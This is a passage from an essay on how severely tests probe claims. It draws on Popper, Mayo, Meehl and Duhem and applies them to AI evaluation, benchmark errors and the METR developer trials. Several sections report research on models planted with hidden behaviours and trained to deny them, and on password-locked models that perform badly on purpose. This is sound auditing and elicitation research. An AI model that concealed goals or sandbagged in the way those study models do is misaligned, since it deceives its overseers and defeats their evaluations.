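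Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the investigation as often as needed. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people from the AI company Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess it, which made 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

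The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. Letting it write the opening words of the model's answers did not help. The rate rose to 51.6% when a second AI model supplied many varied openings, and to 58.0% with a similar tool that had the model continue pieces of raw text. A tool that altered the model's internal workings to make it more honest reduced the rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models reported faults they did not have.

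These rates measure how well an arrangement works, but they depend on how the researchers planted the fault. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest kind, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points, so the clear ranking of tools largely disappeared.

The rates also depend on what auditors know how to do. Two months later, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reported a better version of the honesty tool. On the benchmark's models that had learned their behaviour from documents, the agent succeeded 35–39% of the time with the original tool and 83–91% of the time with the new one. The planted behaviours had not changed, so any score for how well hidden they were would have been out of date within two months.

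Planted behaviours may be too easy to find, as the planted bugs were. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 specially trained models with that of the originals. The differences revealed what the training had been about, even when the models were processing unrelated text. Ordinary training on varied material would probably leave much weaker traces. The paper recommends mixing unrelated material into the training, as long as the planted behaviour survives.

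Some planted behaviours may not survive, or may never have been strong enough. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models against criteria set in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only 7 passed. Failed plants can also make the estimate of real errors too high. If 5 of the pharmacist's 20 planted errors had never made it into the table, finding 15 would mean finding all of them, and the estimate of real errors would fall from 8 to 6.

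Testing auditors on clean models is just as necessary, because an auditor that always reports a fault will never miss one. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) had an AI auditor look for hidden quirks without telling it what they were. When the model had no planted quirk, the auditor correctly reported none only about half the time under two of the prompts given to the model, and rarely under a prompt that forbade the model to deny having a goal. A report saying only that a model has some quirk could therefore favour that conclusion by a Bayes factor of at most about 2 under the first two prompts, and by less when the prompt forbade denial.

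Researchers can sometimes make clean cases when none are available. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) examines audits that look for types of question on which a language model makes more errors. The researchers shuffled the errors at random, so that any pattern the audit found had to be false. On one set of questions, the audit still reported a confirmed pattern 8.4% of the time. When the researchers required candidate patterns to compete with 1,000 meaningless decoys instead of 100, the figure fell to 3.7%.

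Planting a good fault also takes ingenuity. In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026), researchers planted wrong equations in the instructions for software and rewrote nearby explanations that would have given the errors away. A planted fault cannot show how common such faults are. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), which plants hidden pathways inside language models, makes this point about its own results. It adds that three of its four kinds of pathway were visible by design to a simple check, so near-perfect scores on them mean little.

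### A routine design that refuted confident beliefs

A test does not need to be novel to be severe. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR used random assignment, a standard method in medicine, to test whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster, as almost everyone involved believed.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Earlier studies had often counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, which can increase just because AI writes longer code or people divide their work differently. The researchers ruled out these explanations by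 fixing the tasks before the random assignment.

The developers completed 246 tasks. They had predicted that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. Economics experts had predicted a reduction of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

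The developers' own experience was a poor test of whether AI sped them up. They never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI, so they could feel faster whether or not they were. Random assignment could distinguish a real speedup from an imagined one, since only a real one would make the AI tasks shorter on average.

The trial tested some conclusions more severely than others. Calculated from the published interval, severity in Mayo's sense is about 0.99 for the claim that AI slowed these developers on these tasks, and practically 1 for the claim that it saved them less than 20% of their time. A modest bias could overturn the first claim but not the second. METR (2025) considered the conclusion that people are bad at estimating the speedup much more robust than the conclusion that AI slows developers down.

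The developers could choose their own tasks, which was a likely source of bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalled holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

This became a serious problem when METR repeated the experiment, starting in August 2025, with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. However, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were withholding tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR concluded that the true gain was probably larger, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much larger.

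Less than a year later, almost the same design was therefore a much less severe test, because the developers had changed. A score for the design alone could not have shown this. The original slowdown now describes only the tools of early 2025, and later figures come from weaker study designs. In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, but METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculated from the amount of code Anthropic produces that coding agents had more than doubled its researchers' output, though some colleagues dispute this.

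### What effort can stand in for

Effort, cost and the number of attempts are much easier to measure than ingenuity. They are good substitutes for it when each attempt has a known chance of finding the fault. The pharmacist, for example, can calculate how much another twenty random questions about children would add. But when nobody knows whether a method can find the fault, more attempts may add nothing. More than 80 years of computer time added nothing towards finding the 50 documented bugs.

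Even a method that finds faults usually brings diminishing returns. Furia, Meyer and colleagues (2012), in *The Search for the Laws of Automatic Random Testing*, found that the number of faults detected by random tests grows roughly as a power of the logarithm of the number of tests. If the power were 1, going from a thousand tests to a million would only double the number of faults found.

AuditBench allows a more direct comparison between making more attempts and arranging the test differently. One of its models expressed scepticism about regulating AI when someone mentioned specific laws. The auditing agent discovered this in 1 of 16 investigations using conversation alone, and in 15 of 16 when a second model supplied varied openings for the audited model's answers. If the first rate is accurate and the attempts are independent, the agent would need 43 investigations by conversation alone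 to have the same chance of success as one with the supplied openings. Those 43 investigations would also produce 430 guesses, and an auditor who did not already know the answer would have to work out which was right.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the limit on how much the agent could write did not count its tools' work. Extra computation may explain part of the gain, but it cannot explain all of it, since the honesty tool also used extra computation and made the agent less successful.

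Equal effort does not guarantee equally severe tests either. A company that spends a month testing each of two models may still test one much more severely. Anthropic warns about this in an account of its own search for failures in AI models. Its researchers adjusted their scenarios to the models they were working with, so a different model might fail less often only because nobody had found the scenario that brings out its version of the fault.

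Money can improve a test when it removes a specific obstacle. METR paid developers $150 an hour in the first trial and $50 in the second, and thinks the lower rate contributed to the selection problem. Higher pay might persuade more people to submit the tasks they least want to do without AI, which are probably the tasks where AI helps most.

A record of effort also helps critics see what the testers tried and look for what they left out. The record matters mainly when a claim has passed its test, because a wrong dose refutes "never wrong" however little effort the pharmacist spent finding it.

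## When more accurate results make a test more severe

A record of effort is a poor guide to severity. Accuracy looks more promising because scientists already quantify it. If a claim predicts an exact value and the experimenter can measure that value exactly, a false claim has very little chance of passing.

People use "accurate" to mean several different things. A prediction is precise if it allows only a narrow range of results. Random error scatters measurements around some value, and averaging more measurements reduces its effect. Systematic error pushes every measurement in the same direction, so averaging doesn't reduce it, and the measurements can agree closely with one another and all be wrong.

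The engineers at the water plant allowed only for random error. Their 100 measurements averaged 152 degrees, which gave the claim that the water was above 150 a severity of 0.98. But if their thermometer reads two degrees too high, water at exactly 150 degrees would give an average of 152 or less only half the time, so the real severity is 0.50. Taking 10,000 measurements would make the problem worse, because water at 150 degrees would then almost always produce an average within 0.3 degrees of 152, and the engineers would calculate a severity of practically 1 for the false claim that it was above 151.

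### Precise results from large samples

Popper worked out an example that combines precision and sample size. The claim is that a coin is fair. In one report, the proportion of heads in a million tosses is within 0.00135 of one half, which means between 498,650 and 501,350 heads. In another, the proportion of heads in a hundred tosses is within 0.135 of one half, which means between 37 and 63 heads.

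If the coin is fair, each report has a probability of 0.993 of being true. Judged by likelihood alone, the two reports support the claim equally well, a result Popper called "unsatisfactory, not to say paradoxical". His measure E separates them because it also depends on how probable each report was without the claim. By the rule he took from Laplace, that probability is the width of the range, which is 0.0027 for the million tosses and 0.27 for the hundred. Popper gives E as 0.9946 for the million and 0.7606 for the hundred.

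The figure of 0.7606 appears to be a slip. Popper seems to have used half the width of the range (0.135) instead of the full width, which gives 0.57. The larger sample scores higher with either width.

A narrow margin needs a large sample. If Popper had demanded a margin of 0.00135 from a hundred tosses, exactly 50 of them would have had to be heads, and a fair coin gives that result only 8% of the time. Yet this kind of problem hardly lowers E. A report of exactly 500,000 heads in a million tosses would score 0.9975, higher than the report with the margin, although a fair coin gives that total less than once in a thousand attempts. By Popper's own formula, E keeps rising as the margin shrinks, although he states that it is highest at a margin of 0.00135. He therefore needs his separate condition that the result should follow, or almost follow, from the claim.

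The same example shows why Popper did not want to measure evidence by a single probability. The probability of heads on the next toss is one half before anyone tosses the coin, and it is still one half after a million tosses that split almost evenly. The tosses must have provided some evidence, and Popper's answer is that they corroborated the claim that the coin is fair. Bayesians can reply that they also assign a probability to each possible bias of the coin, and that these probabilities concentrate on biases near one half as the tosses accumulate.

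### Why better instruments can make a test easier

The claim about the coin predicts an exact proportion, but many theories predict only a direction, such as that one group will score higher than another. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, argued that better measurement usually makes a theory's test harder to pass in physics, where theories tend to predict exact values, but easier to pass in psychology, where they tend to predict only a direction.

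Meehl starts from the observation that nearly everything in psychology is at least slightly related to nearly everything else. He gives the example of a father's religion and how fast his child names colours. Religion is related to social class, which is related to vocabulary and to eagerness to please teachers, so the children's average speed almost certainly differs slightly between denominations. Meehl and his colleague David Lykken had data on more than 55,000 high-school seniors in Minnesota, covering 45 variables such as birth order, choice of college and interest in woodworking. They found a statistically significant relationship in 91% of the possible pairs of variables.

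Meehl then imagines drawing theories from one urn and experiments from another, so that the two are unrelated. Nearly every experiment involves some real difference, and half the time the difference goes in the direction the theory predicts. A small experiment would usually miss the difference, but a perfect one would always find it, so a worthless theory would pass half its tests. Meehl compares this to a weather theory that correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half of April days.

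The table gives an example with invented figures. The true difference between two groups is 0.1 standard deviations, and it is equally likely to go in either direction. One worthless theory predicts only the direction, and passes if the difference is significant at the 5% level in the predicted direction. Another predicts a difference of exactly 0.3 standard deviations, and passes if that value lies within the 95% confidence interval.

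| People in each group | Chance that the directional prediction passes | Chance that the exact prediction passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 66% |
| 500 | 24% | 6% |
| 5,000 | 50% | Practically 0% |

A correct exact prediction would pass 95% of the time at any sample size. With 50 people per group, the test of the directional prediction is more severe than the test of the exact one, because the interval around the result is so wide that it includes many wrong values. As the data improve, the test of the exact prediction becomes the more severe of the two.

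If a claim is only that one group scores higher than another, a larger sample tests it more severely, just as more readings from a good thermometer would test "above 150 degrees" more severely. METR's first trial tested a claim of this kind, that AI tools made developers faster. Meehl's paradox arises when someone treats the direction of a difference as evidence for a theory that explains it, since many other theories would predict the same direction. Meehl thought that random assignment would reduce this problem but not remove it, because almost any treatment slightly affects people's attention or motivation.

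A theory can face a harder test if it predicts the direction of several results at once. A worthless theory would get ten independent predictions right only about once in a thousand tries. But the predictions may not be independent. If social class affects all ten outcomes, a theory that gets one right by chance may get most of the others right too.

Another remedy is to stop counting trivial differences. Serlin (2002), in *Constructive Criticism*, recommends that researchers fix a range in advance and test whether the effect lies outside it. If passing required a difference significantly greater than 0.2 standard deviations, the directional theory in the table would have less than a 1% chance of passing with 50 people per group, and an even lower chance with more. Researchers would still have to justify the choice of 0.2.

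Gelman doesn't think psychologists should respond to Meehl's paper by making exact predictions like those of physics, because any such model of human behaviour would be grossly oversimplified (*OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and*, 2026). He would rather they built the best models they can and improved them as new data reveal faults. This is sensible advice, but it gives up the exact predictions that allow accurate results to make tests so severe in physics.

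### Scoring a near miss

In 1990 Meehl proposed a score that rewards a risky prediction even if it narrowly misses. Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, sets it out as follows:

corroboration index = closeness × intolerance

closeness = 1 − (distance from the result to the predicted range / range of possible results)

intolerance = 1 − (width of the predicted range / range of possible results)

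Suppose a theory predicts that a group's average IQ will be between 111 and 114, and the average turns out to be 117. If possible results run from 55 to 145, they span 90 points. The prediction is 3 points wide and misses by 3 points, so closeness and intolerance are both 1 − 3/90, or 0.967, and the index is 0.93. If a theory predicts only "above 100", its prediction is correct, but its index is 0.50 because it allows half of the possible range.

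It seems reasonable for a bold near miss to score higher than a vague success, but the scores depend on which results count as possible. If the group consists of university students and nobody would expect an average outside 100 to 130, the near miss scores 0.81 and the vague prediction scores zero, because it rules out none of those results. If we allow everything from 0 to 200, the near miss scores 0.97. Background knowledge can make some ranges more reasonable than others, but it is seldom enough to determine a single range, and anyone who wants a better score can choose a wider one.

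The index also leaves out random error. An average of 117 from five people scores the same as an average of 117 from 5,000, although the average of five could easily have been ten points higher or lower.

### When an AI system passes every trial

Evaluators of AI systems often have a simpler kind of result, in which the system passes every trial. If it really fails a proportion p of the time, the probability that it passes n trials in a row is

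(1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 1%, the probability of seeing no failures is 0.82 in twenty trials and 0.05 in three hundred. On Mayo's account, three hundred clean trials therefore give the claim "the failure rate is below 1%" a severity of 0.95. The same formula gives R-BED's figure of 2,995 trials for a limit of 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials evaluators need is 3 divided by the failure rate they want to rule out. If they decide in advance to tolerate a single failure, ruling out 1% takes 473 trials instead of 300.

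These numbers are large for an evaluation, but people use a popular product far more often than that. A system that has passed 2,995 trials could still fail almost a thousand times in a million uses.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which is easier to overlook than the requirement that they be drawn from the cases that matter. Suppose evaluators ask twenty questions fifteen times each, and the system always fails on certain questions and never on others. They learn no more from these three hundred trials than from asking each question once. A system that fails on 1% of questions would pass all the trials with a probability of 0.82, not the 0.05 that the formula gives for three hundred independent trials.

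Real results show this kind of clustering. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had AI models attempt each question in several physics benchmarks four times. On a corrected version of the physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol was right in 78.7% of its attempts and solved 91.4% of the questions at least once. It would have solved 99.8% at least once if every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, so its failures were concentrated on particular questions. Repeating the same questions gives a more accurate estimate of how the model does on them, but new questions are needed to estimate how it does on others.

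Trials can also depend on one another because the tasks are linked. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, once with web access and once without. An agent based on the model GLM 5.3 solved 21 with the web and 26 without it. The difference came largely from one sign error, which the agent made early in a set of linked problems during the run with web access and carried through the rest of the set.

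Each agent attempted the full set only once under each condition, and Chandra and colleagues warn about the resulting uncertainty. The best agent, GPT-6-Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access. If we treat the problems as a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 89% to almost 100%. The score is therefore strong evidence against a success rate of 80%, but we cannot use it to distinguish 95% from 99%.

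### Forecasting failures that have not happened

A trial in which a model doesn't give an unwanted answer can still show how likely that answer was. A language model's answers usually vary randomly, so a request for dangerous instructions may fail nine thousand times and then succeed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the probability of the unwanted answer for each request, instead of recording only whether it appeared. Even tiny probabilities matter when there are many requests. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed.

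The researchers use the worst requests in a small test to predict how bad the worst ones will be in a much larger set. They convert each request's probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly along a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to requests so rare that the small test probably contained none.

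In one set of forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, the average error was a factor of about fifty (1.7 powers of ten). Their method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

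The researchers gave these forecasts a genuine test by generating the larger sets. But those sets were at most a thousand times larger than the small tests, and products may receive billions of requests. The method also assumes that requests in testing and in use come from the same distribution, which would be false if attackers adapted their requests to a model's weaknesses. A developer who uses the method can learn about one-in-a-million failures with far fewer than the millions of trials otherwise needed, but has to trust that the line stays straight.

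### When the marking is wrong

These calculations hold only if the grader, whether a person or a program, marks every answer correctly. If the grader misses half of all failures, a system with a 1% failure rate would pass 300 trials 22% of the time instead of 5%. A grader that wrongly rejects one correct answer in a thousand would report at least one failure in 2,995 trials about 95% of the time, even if the system never failed. To rule out very rare failures, evaluators therefore need marking errors to be rarer still, or they have to recheck every reported failure.

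Marking errors also tend to come in groups. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines benchmarks in which AI models apply written rules. In one benchmark on taxes, the program that produced the reference answers left out a rule that a certain amount could not fall below zero. When the auditors restored the rule, 27 of the 300 reference answers changed. Under the original answers, a model that followed the instructions perfectly would have scored at most 91%, and adding more questions from the same program would not have fixed the problem.

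Experts make such mistakes too. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6-Astra's answers wrong. They then consulted the physicists who had contributed those problems, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once the physicists corrected these errors, the agent's answers turned out to be right. With only 50 problems, each error had lowered the agent's score by two percentage points. The agent's only remaining wrong answer was to a problem that no agent solved, which asked for the equation of a plotted curve. After the final runs, the researchers also discovered that two other problems had not fully specified their conventions, so they accepted each of the conventions the agents had used.

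Rechecking an answer key only where a model disagrees with it removes errors that lower the model's score but leaves any that raise it. This bias is probably small for these physics problems. The answers were numbers that were hard to guess, so an agent would be very unlikely to reach the same wrong number as an expert by luck. It could still do so by making the same mistake, which may be more likely because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems.

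Which answers get rechecked matters more in the work of Ansari and colleagues, who asked physicists to audit six benchmarks. They classified 308 errors and attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to graders, and only 19 to the model. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

Among the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the auditors examined only those on which all of GPT-5.6-Sol's answers had been marked wrong. They dropped 86 of the 202 questions as faulty, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Dropping 86 questions on which the model had scored almost nothing would be enough to produce a rise of this size. Any question on which the model had matched a wrong reference answer stayed in.

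The audit of CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the physics of materials, is better evidence because the auditors checked every question regardless of what the model had answered. They repaired 29 questions and dropped only one. With the same grader, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Faults in the questions and reference answers were much of the reason the original benchmark had seemed to refute the claim that the model could solve most problems of this kind very reliably.

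Faulty marking can also make models look better than they are. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 documents in a benchmark for sorting scanned pages into types such as letters and invoices, and found that about 10.5% had the wrong label. If the labels in the test portion are equally bad, a model that sorted every page correctly would score about 89.5%, and a model could reach the highest published score, 98.8%, only by reproducing many of the wrong labels. More than a third of the test pages have a near-copy in the training data, which makes the wrong labels easier to reproduce. Two successive versions of one well-known model differ by only 0.19 percentage points. With a difference that small, the benchmark hardly tests which version sorts documents better, even though its 40,000 test pages make the random error small.

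Wrong labels can persist because developers copy them from one benchmark into another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for them with a statistical method that exam designers use to estimate how hard questions are and how able the test-takers are. Of the questions the method flagged, 81% had a wrong label or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of those it did not flag. The paper also compares reward models, which score other models' answers during training. One reward model agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, while its peers agreed with 38%. That model may have seen the benchmark during training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark's answers. In either case, its high agreement with the answer key is weak evidence that it can recognise a correct answer.

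## How a test depends on auxiliary assumptions

Anyone who marks a test assumes that the answer key is right, and always assumes other things too. For example, a pharmacist who marks a hospital chatbot's dose for a child as wrong also assumes that nobody entered the child's weight in pounds instead of kilograms. If either of these auxiliary assumptions is false, the chatbot may not have made a mistake.

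### What a failed prediction refutes

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that physicists never test a hypothesis alone. Let h be the claim, e the predicted result, and a₁ to aₙ the auxiliary assumptions. The argument then runs:

h, a₁, a₂, … and aₙ together imply e.

e does not happen.

Therefore at least one of h, a₁, a₂, … and aₙ is false.

When a prediction fails, logic alone does not determine whether the claim or an auxiliary assumption is false. *Five Duhemian Theses* (1975) quotes Duhem as saying that "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, a draft encyclopedia entry, explains that the assumptions are unavoidable because a single hypothesis implies nothing about what we should observe. For example, "The chatbot never gives a wrong dose" implies nothing about the marks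 on the pharmacist's sheet until we add that the sheet is a reliable record of right and wrong doses. A wrong dose would refute the claim, but a cross on the sheet refutes it only if the cross is correct.

Bayesians can work out how likely it is that a failed test is due to a false auxiliary assumption rather than a false claim, if somebody supplies the probabilities. Suppose the test relies on five independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true. The probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or 0.77, so there is a 23% chance that at least one is false. Suppose also that when at least one is false, there is a 50% chance that the test reports a mistake the chatbot did not make. The test's twenty questions about children's doses would then report at least one mistake 11% of the time if the chatbot were perfect, and 83% of the time if it got 8% of children's doses wrong.

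If the test reports a mistake, a pharmacist who thought there was a 50% chance that the chatbot is never wrong should lower that to 12%. A colleague who started at 90% should lower it only to 55%, and can reasonably still think it more likely than not that the chatbot is never wrong and the test was at fault.

### How a false assumption lets a false claim pass

A false assumption can produce a pass as well as a failure, although philosophers usually discuss Duhem's problem in terms of failures. If the chatbot's maker and the printer of the dose table copied the same misprint, the pharmacist will mark a wrong dose as correct. If the maker supplied a better version for the test than the one it sells, even a flawless test may provide little evidence about the product.

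In the worst case, a false assumption among the same five hides the chatbot's fault completely. The faulty chatbot then passes if at least one assumption is false (probability 0.23), or if all five are true and it happens to answer every question correctly (0.77 × 0.19, or 0.15). The chance of exposing the fault therefore falls from 81% to about 63%. Asking more children's questions would raise this chance, but never above 77%.

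Such calculations are rarely possible, because nobody knows how to arrive at a figure like the 95%. Someone could check a sample of dose tables and count the misprints, but there is no similar record of how often chatbots behave differently on a ward than they did in a test.

The assumptions also may not be independent. If we know only that each of the five is 95% likely to be true, the probability that all are true could be anywhere from 75%, if no two are ever false together, to 95%, if they are always false together. The number of assumptions also depends on who wrote the list, which leaves out any that nobody noticed.

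### A precise result and a loose cable

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, which ran a particle detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. The physicists had timed these nearly massless particles over the 730 kilometres from CERN, the laboratory near Geneva, and found that they arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. The physicists estimated a random error of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 7.4, which together make about 10, so the result was six standard errors from zero. If the assumptions behind those estimates were true, "faster than light" would have passed with a severity of practically 1 on Mayo's account.

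CERN had sent the neutrinos in long pulses, which made it hard to tell when any particular neutrino had left, and some suspected that this had caused an error. In the autumn the physicists repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses and found about the same lead over light. This tested the assumption about the pulses well, but it did not test the equipment that carried the time signals, which was the same as before.

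The fault was in that equipment. A fibre-optic cable carrying the time signal to the detector's clock was not fully plugged in, which delayed the signal and made the neutrinos appear early. A second fault, in the clock itself, had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. After correcting both, the collaboration found a lead of 6.5 nanoseconds, which is less than the measurement's uncertainty. ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, also found that the neutrinos did not travel faster than light.

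The physicists could also check the clock without neutrinos from CERN, because particles from cosmic rays sometimes crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector called LVD. When the two teams compared their records, they found that OPERA's times had shifted by about 73 nanoseconds between 2008 and 2011. This comparison tested the false assumption that OPERA's clock was accurate. Timing more neutrinos from CERN would only have made the wrong result more precise.

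### Why connections cut both ways

OPERA's measurements relied on the assumption that every cable and clock worked properly, so defenders of Einstein's relativity could blame the equipment instead of the theory. Such assumptions make a claim harder to refute, and Popper was referring to them when he said that well-corroborated theories make little use of them.

But the claim about fast neutrinos could also be checked against results that did not come from OPERA. In 1987 astronomers saw a star explode about 168,000 light-years away. If its neutrinos had been faster than light by the fraction OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light. They arrived about three hours before it, a gap astronomers could explain because light takes longer to escape from an exploding star. The physicists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow (2011) calculated that neutrinos travelling faster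 than light should lose much of their energy on the way to Italy. ICARUS looked for this loss and did not find it.

The neutrinos from the star had far less energy than OPERA's, so someone defending the faster-than-light result could assume that only energetic neutrinos exceed the speed of light. This extra assumption removes the conflict, but OPERA's measurements showed no sign that the neutrinos' speed depended on their energy within the range they covered.

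The number of assumptions behind a test is therefore a poor guide to its severity. The same assumption can weaken or strengthen a test, depending on how well people have checked it. If its only support is the prediction it helps to derive, it mostly gives people something other than the claim to blame when the prediction fails. If it is a law that other people have tested in other ways, it gives the claim another way to fail the test.

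### Which rescues are legitimate

When a prediction fails, people can rescue the claim by changing an assumption. In section 20 of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper proposed that scientists should accept a new auxiliary assumption only if it makes the whole system more testable. Astronomers who attributed the motion of Uranus to an unknown planet could calculate where to look for it, so their assumption met this condition.

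Popper's example of a bad rescue was Marxism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought Marxists had made a real prediction, that capitalism would collapse first in the most developed economies. When the first communist revolutions happened in less developed ones, Marxists could blame counter-revolutionaries for capitalism's survival, but they did not say which actions were responsible or what to expect instead. Popper concluded that their theory was no longer scientific.

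A rescue that satisfies his rule may still be false. Leverrier, who had helped to find Neptune, later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. This proposal was just as testable, but astronomers never found Vulcan, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the orbit without it.

Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's, thought the rule too weak to expose a theory to refutation. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he imagined an astronomer who sees a planet stray from the path Newton's law predicts. The astronomer blames an unknown planet. When telescopes do not find it, he suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding it. When a satellite does not find the cloud, he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Each suggestion obeys Popper's rule because it is testable, but the astronomer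 never has to give up Newton's law.

Lakatos therefore proposed judging a whole series of changes. A research programme is progressing if its changes predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if they only account for facts already known. This fairly describes the difference between Neptune and the astronomer's dust cloud. But the criterion has no deadline, so a defender can always ask for more time.

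Bamford (1989) makes a different criticism in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, denying that the motion of Uranus counted against Newton's law even provisionally. Astronomers knew very little about the region beyond Uranus and had assumed for convenience that it contained no large planet. Blaming that assumption was reasonable before anyone found Neptune, and would have remained so if the planet had proved too faint to see. Bamford thinks that Lakatos, like Popper, sees great theories as constantly under attack, and so imagines that scientists need dogmatism to defend them.

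Bamford's point improves on Popper's rule, under which a rescue is judged by what it predicts, regardless of how well supported the blamed assumption was. If the pharmacist finds a misprint in the dose table, correcting it is obviously right, even though the correction yields no new prediction about the chatbot. Bamford also denies that a rescue is bad just because it narrows a theory. "Never wrong, provided the weight is in kilograms" is a narrower claim than "never wrong" and may well be true, and the hospital only needs to know that it is now buying a product with a weaker guarantee.

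### Testing assumptions one at a time

Mayo answers Duhem by arguing that investigators can test the assumptions separately. Another experiment may identify the faulty assumption even though logic alone does not. She holds that a good inquiry must at least be able to start tracing its anomalies to their sources.

The 1919 eclipse is a hard case. Photographs from the Sobral expedition's second telescope gave a deflection of about 0.93 arcseconds, close to the 0.87 derived from Newton's theory and far from Einstein's 1.75. The astronomers' reason for setting this result aside, that the sun's heat had distorted the telescope's mirror, looks like a convenient excuse.

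Mayo defends the decision. When the astronomers developed the photographs, hours after the eclipse and before anyone had measured a deflection, they noted that the images were out of focus. A change of focus alters the scale of a photograph, which can be mistaken for the small shift they were looking for or hide it, so the photographs could not test either theory well. In 1979 the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the photographs with modern equipment and obtained 1.55, with an uncertainty of 0.34. That agrees with Einstein's figure and is two standard errors from Newton's.

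Every such check has its own assumptions. Popper recognised that checking them could go on for ever, and held that scientists have to stop at statements they agree to accept for the time being. In practice this regress does little harm if the checks rely on different assumptions. At OPERA, the cosmic-ray check did not depend on the pulses from CERN, but the second neutrino measurement depended on the same loose cable as the first.

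### What evaluators of AI systems have to assume

Evaluators of AI systems face Duhem's problem with assumptions that are harder to check than a cable connection. One is that their elicitation (the prompts, tools and training they used) brought out what the system can do. Poor elicitation can make the claim "the model can solve these problems" fail a test when it is true, and the claim "the model cannot help to make a weapon" pass when it is false. Safety claims are often claims that a model cannot do something.

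Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested elicitation directly in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Further training on a few good examples was often enough. This is the planted-fault method again, so a deliberately hidden ability may be easier to recover than one nobody knows about.

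Evaluators also assume construct validity, meaning that their tasks measure the ability they name. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only about half came with any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. In one of the paper's examples, the questions come from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model could do well on the exam and still make mistakes with awkward numbers. A high score would therefore be much better evidence that the model can solve problems like these than that it can do mathematics in general.

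### A failure that critics blamed on the test

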